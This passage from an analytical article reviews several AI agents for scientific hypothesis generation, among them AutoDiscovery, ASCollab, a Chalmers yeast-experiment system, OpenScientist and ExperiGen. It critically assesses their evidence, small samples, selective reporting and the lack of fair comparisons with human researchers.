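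*Immune infiltration in invasive lobular breast cancer* (Desmedt, Salgado and colleagues, 2018) reported evidence that points the opposite way. Among tumours positive for oestrogen receptors and negative for HER2, the level of lymphocytes, the group of immune cells that includes T-cells, was about 21% lower in lobular tumours than in ductal ones. Both results can be true, because gene activity in a mixed sample isn't a count of cells, and fewer T-cells could each carry more PD-1. The obvious next test would be to stain lobular and ductal tumours side by side.

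### Whether immunotherapy helps

Ai2's announcement (2026) suggests that immunotherapy might benefit patients with lobular cancer as a group. Lobular cancer makes up roughly 15% of breast cancers diagnosed in the United States each year. None of the follow-up measured whether these patients benefit. Showing that blocking PD-1 or PD-L1 helps them would take a trial, and the little trial evidence so far is mixed.

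In *PD-L1 blockade in combination with carboplatin as immune induction*, Voorwerk, Isaeva and colleagues (2023) gave a drug that blocks PD-L1, together with low-dose chemotherapy, to 23 patients whose lobular cancer had spread. Tumours shrank substantially in four patients and stayed stable for at least 24 weeks in two more, so 26% benefited (95% confidence interval 10% to 48%). Those who benefited included four of the five patients with triple-negative disease but only two of the 18 with hormone-sensitive disease, which is by far the more common kind.

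The trial met its target for continuing to a second stage, but Voorwerk and colleagues stopped it because most responses were short and occurred in triple-negative disease. There was no control group, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the immunotherapy. Most patients had already had several treatments, and earlier-stage tumours may respond better. The evidence reasonably supports including lobular cancer in future trials, as Majumder and colleagues recommend, but not treating patients with immunotherapy now.

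### Ten student teams

In spring 2026, students at the University of Washington tried AutoDiscovery on materials science and related fields. According to Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery*, 25 teams proposed a dataset and a question, and instructors and Ai2 researchers chose ten projects. Students from the other teams joined the chosen projects, and instructors narrowed some of the datasets. People had therefore made important choices before the agent started. Ai2 describes four of the projects.

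*Batteries.* AutoDiscovery found a correlation suggesting that the periodic tests used to check the health of lithium-ion cells may speed up ageing. The same correlation could appear even if testing did no harm, for example if cells that had been in use for longer had also had more tests. A controlled experiment could assign identical cells at random to frequent or infrequent testing.

*Polymers.* According to an old rule, the two standard ways to estimate the electric charge on an atom disagree most on atoms that attract electrons strongly, such as oxygen. The students found an apparent exception in data from six million polymer simulations. They traced the rule to the original paper and found no published explanation for the exception, so it remains an open question.

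One team was building proteins that switch on only under light, which requires inserting a light-sensitive segment at the right place. AutoDiscovery generated the hypothesis that insertions work when a few strong contacts, rather than many weak ones, hold the segment in place. This matched every design the team had tested in the laboratory, but it also matched a long-established principle of protein binding, so it was probably more useful as a design rule than as a discovery.

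When AutoDiscovery analyzed data on 24,000 simulated nuclear reactor configurations, about half of its hypotheses were illogical and none were worth pursuing. From real reactor physics measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads. Students sorted these by physical plausibility and checked the strongest against the literature, but Ai2 reports no experiments testing the leads.

The reactor team said simulated data misled AutoDiscovery because it judges surprise against real-world measurements. This can't be the full explanation, because the polymer data also came from simulations and did produce a lead. Someone may have chosen the reactor configurations to cover a range of designs. Relationships between the input columns would then reflect that choice rather than physics, and an agent that didn't know this could easily propose nonsense.

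### Cancer data with no set question

*Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025) describes ASCollab, a system of 16 agents. Each agent investigates the data, can ask others for help, and writes a report. Other agents review the reports, and the better half enter a shared archive for later work to build on. The agents received data on kidney cancer, pancreatic cancer and a lymphoma from The Cancer Genome Atlas, and were told to find something new and significant, but were given no research question. Besides these data, they had access to the literature and lists of biological pathways and drug targets.

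Sixteen agents connected by a shared archive produced 640 reports over 40 rounds. An expert rated the 25 reports that the system had ranked highest, along with 25 from agents that worked separately. The connected agents' findings scored higher on novelty and quality. They were also more varied, while nearly half of the separate agents' findings overlapped substantially. The comparison supports using a shared archive, though it depends on one expert's ratings.

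Three findings were examined more closely. One reproduced the known role of the gene BIRC5 in kidney cancer and added a second gene that might suppress tumours. Another, also in kidney cancer, linked several genes to ferroptosis, a form of cell death. The third was a pair of possible drug targets in pancreatic cancer.

Other researchers independently published parts of the ferroptosis and pancreatic findings in 2025, after the language model's training data ended in October 2023. Since the agents could search the literature, Liu and colleagues checked the log for the ferroptosis finding and found that the agent had not retrieved the later paper. The overlap is good evidence that the agents can produce ideas specialists consider publishable, but weaker evidence that the ideas are true, particularly if the later papers used the same public data. No laboratory has tested the findings, and Liu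 and colleagues call them candidate hypotheses.

### Yeast experiments

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that did more laboratory work. Its hypotheses came from a logic program and a regression, not a language model. The logic program searched about 60,000 facts about baker's yeast from public databases for rules, such as which strains resist a certain chemical. The regression then linked these rules to a table of amino-acid levels in 4,678 strains, each missing one gene, which produced 1,933 hypotheses. Language-model agents designed the experiments, and robots carried out most of the work.

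The system selected hypotheses with high regression weights, and Brunnsåker and colleagues report results for nine of them. Most tests involved adding a nutrient to yeast under chemical stress and measuring whether the cells grew better or worse than expected.

| Result | Hypotheses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the predicted direction | 3 | Arginine made caffeine more harmful |
| Change in the opposite direction | 3 | Lysine protected cells in concentrated sugar |
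| No clear change | 3 | Arginine did not protect cells from lithium |

Of the six with a clear change, three changed in the predicted direction, the number expected by chance. The hypotheses also assumed that adding a nutrient would raise its level inside the cell. Both this rise and the predicted change occurred only for arginine and caffeine.

The experiments were still informative. When a test with formic acid did not go as predicted, the system used the new measurements to choose another compound, aminoadipate, which partly protected the cells. That result needs some caution because aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic on their own. The system also records failures in a database. It checked one of the nine hypotheses against data from an earlier experiment instead of running a new one, and the data didn't support it.

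Wik (2026) announced the work for Chalmers in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. People still prepared solutions, moved some plates and files by hand, and reviewed each experiment for safety. The language models also performed poorly on hypotheses that combined several conditions and sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong, which makes it harder to test interactions in practice.

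### Questions from clinicians

OpenScientist begins with a question that a scientist defines. It then reads the literature, proposes hypotheses and analyses data. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, published in *Nature Medicine* in November, had specialists judge it on five cases:

- It measured how well blood tests for Alzheimer's disease perform.
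- It built a model from blood proteins that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data it had not seen.
- It proposed how tau, a protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's disease, might be linked to changes in the acidity of lysosomes, which break down waste in cells.
- It generated hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that held up in an outside group of patients, with a weaker signal in randomized controls.
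- It agreed with an independent human analysis of protein data in a blinded comparison planned in advance.

The survival model passed a test on new patients, but the tau mechanism still needs an experiment. The blinded comparison is the best protection against generous judging, but it shows only that the agent can match a human analysis, not that it finds more. Roberts and colleagues estimate that the system did in minutes what takes people months, but they did not measure what researchers find with and without it.

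### From online arguments to a web form

*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* describes ExperiGen, which often starts with text or images, such as speeches, online arguments and web pages, instead of a usable table. A language model creates the columns as it goes, for instance by marking whether each argument cites a source. This gives the agent more freedom than a fixed table does, but marking errors can produce false relationships.

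An example from US Congress speeches shows why the agent needs to revise its hypotheses. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed to identify Republicans. ExperiGen then adjusted for the congressional session as a possible confounder, and the relationship disappeared. The majority party uses the phrase most, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

Five professors reviewed 25 hypotheses about what makes online arguments persuasive and rated 88% of them moderately or strongly novel. The share they considered worth pursuing is 70% in the paper's summary but 76% in its main text, and only 76% corresponds to a whole number of hypotheses (19 of 25). A literature search across all the datasets found that only about 40% of the statistically significant hypotheses were absent from earlier research. The 88% and 40% figures cover different sets of hypotheses, but the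 gap suggests that expert ratings alone may overstate novelty.

The researchers ran a live experiment with a large consumer brand to test one hypothesis, that sign-up forms do better when they are centred on the page and have a soft shadow. The website randomly sent half its traffic to a page with this design and the rest to the existing page. The new page brought in about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one 3,400, an increase of 344%.

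This is the clearest causal evidence in any of these cases, because visitors did not choose which page they saw. The hypothesis predicted a factor of 3.8, and the experiment gave 4.4. Effects found through a search usually shrink on new data, but this one grew, which may be because the old page was unusually poor. The experiment tested the whole design at once, so it can't separate the effect of the position from that of the shadow. It is also a single result from one company's web form and provides little evidence about the hypotheses on persuasion.

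### Formulaic papers from a health survey

Hypotheses that take little effort to generate can also do harm if people publish them without further tests. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) offers free data on the health, diet and blood chemistry of thousands of Americans. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers from about a decade that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single disease. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in the first nine months or so of 2024.

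Many of these papers followed a template in which researchers chose one variable and one illness, ran a regression and reported the association. This approach ignores interactions and other causes, and the researchers rarely corrected for the number of relationships that they or others had tested. Some papers used only certain years of the survey without a clear reason, which may be a sign that the researchers had searched for a significant result. When Suchak and colleagues applied a correction for false discoveries to 28 associations with depression, only 13 remained significant.

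AI's part in this is uncertain. Language models make it easy to write both the code and the text, but the counts don't show how any particular paper was written. The timing fits only partly, because the first jump, from four papers a year to 33, came almost entirely before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. Paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced articles, and ready-made software for the survey could explain much of the growth. Agents could still make the problem worse, since a system like AutoDiscovery can test more associations in a day than all 341 papers reported.

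### Missing failures and missing comparisons

The successful cases are a selected group. Developers wrote or co-wrote nearly all the accounts, and they are less likely to publish a paper about a tool that found nothing. Summaries for the public are even more selective. The September newsletter from Ai2 (2026) describes the breast-cancer case but omits the unguided run that found nothing useful. In Ai2's earlier announcement, a data scientist at the cancer institute says that AutoDiscovery's hypotheses have so far held up in validation, but the paper reports follow-up with new evidence for only one. Majumder and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to check every surprising result and expect some to be wrong.

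These samples are too small to estimate precisely how often an agent's leads are correct. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate from about 3% to 100%. The yeast system's three correct predictions out of nine are compatible with a rate from about 7% to 70%. The yeast result is still more informative than a single success because the researchers also reported the failures.

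The lack of a fair comparison with people is an even larger gap. An oncologist spent four hours commenting on AutoDiscovery's first results. With the same four hours and a literature search, the oncologist might have found the 2018 paper on lobular cancer. An analyst with ordinary statistical software might also have found the battery correlation or the better web form. A useful study would give analysts the same data and the same amount of time, randomly assign half of them to work with an agent, and test each group's best hypotheses on new samples.

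Providence is now installing AutoDiscovery to run on its own protected patient data. This could test novelty better than a famous public dataset, because far fewer researchers have searched the data and a language model is unlikely to have read papers about it. To estimate a success rate, the team would need to choose which hypotheses to check using a rule fixed in advance, and publish the ones that fail.
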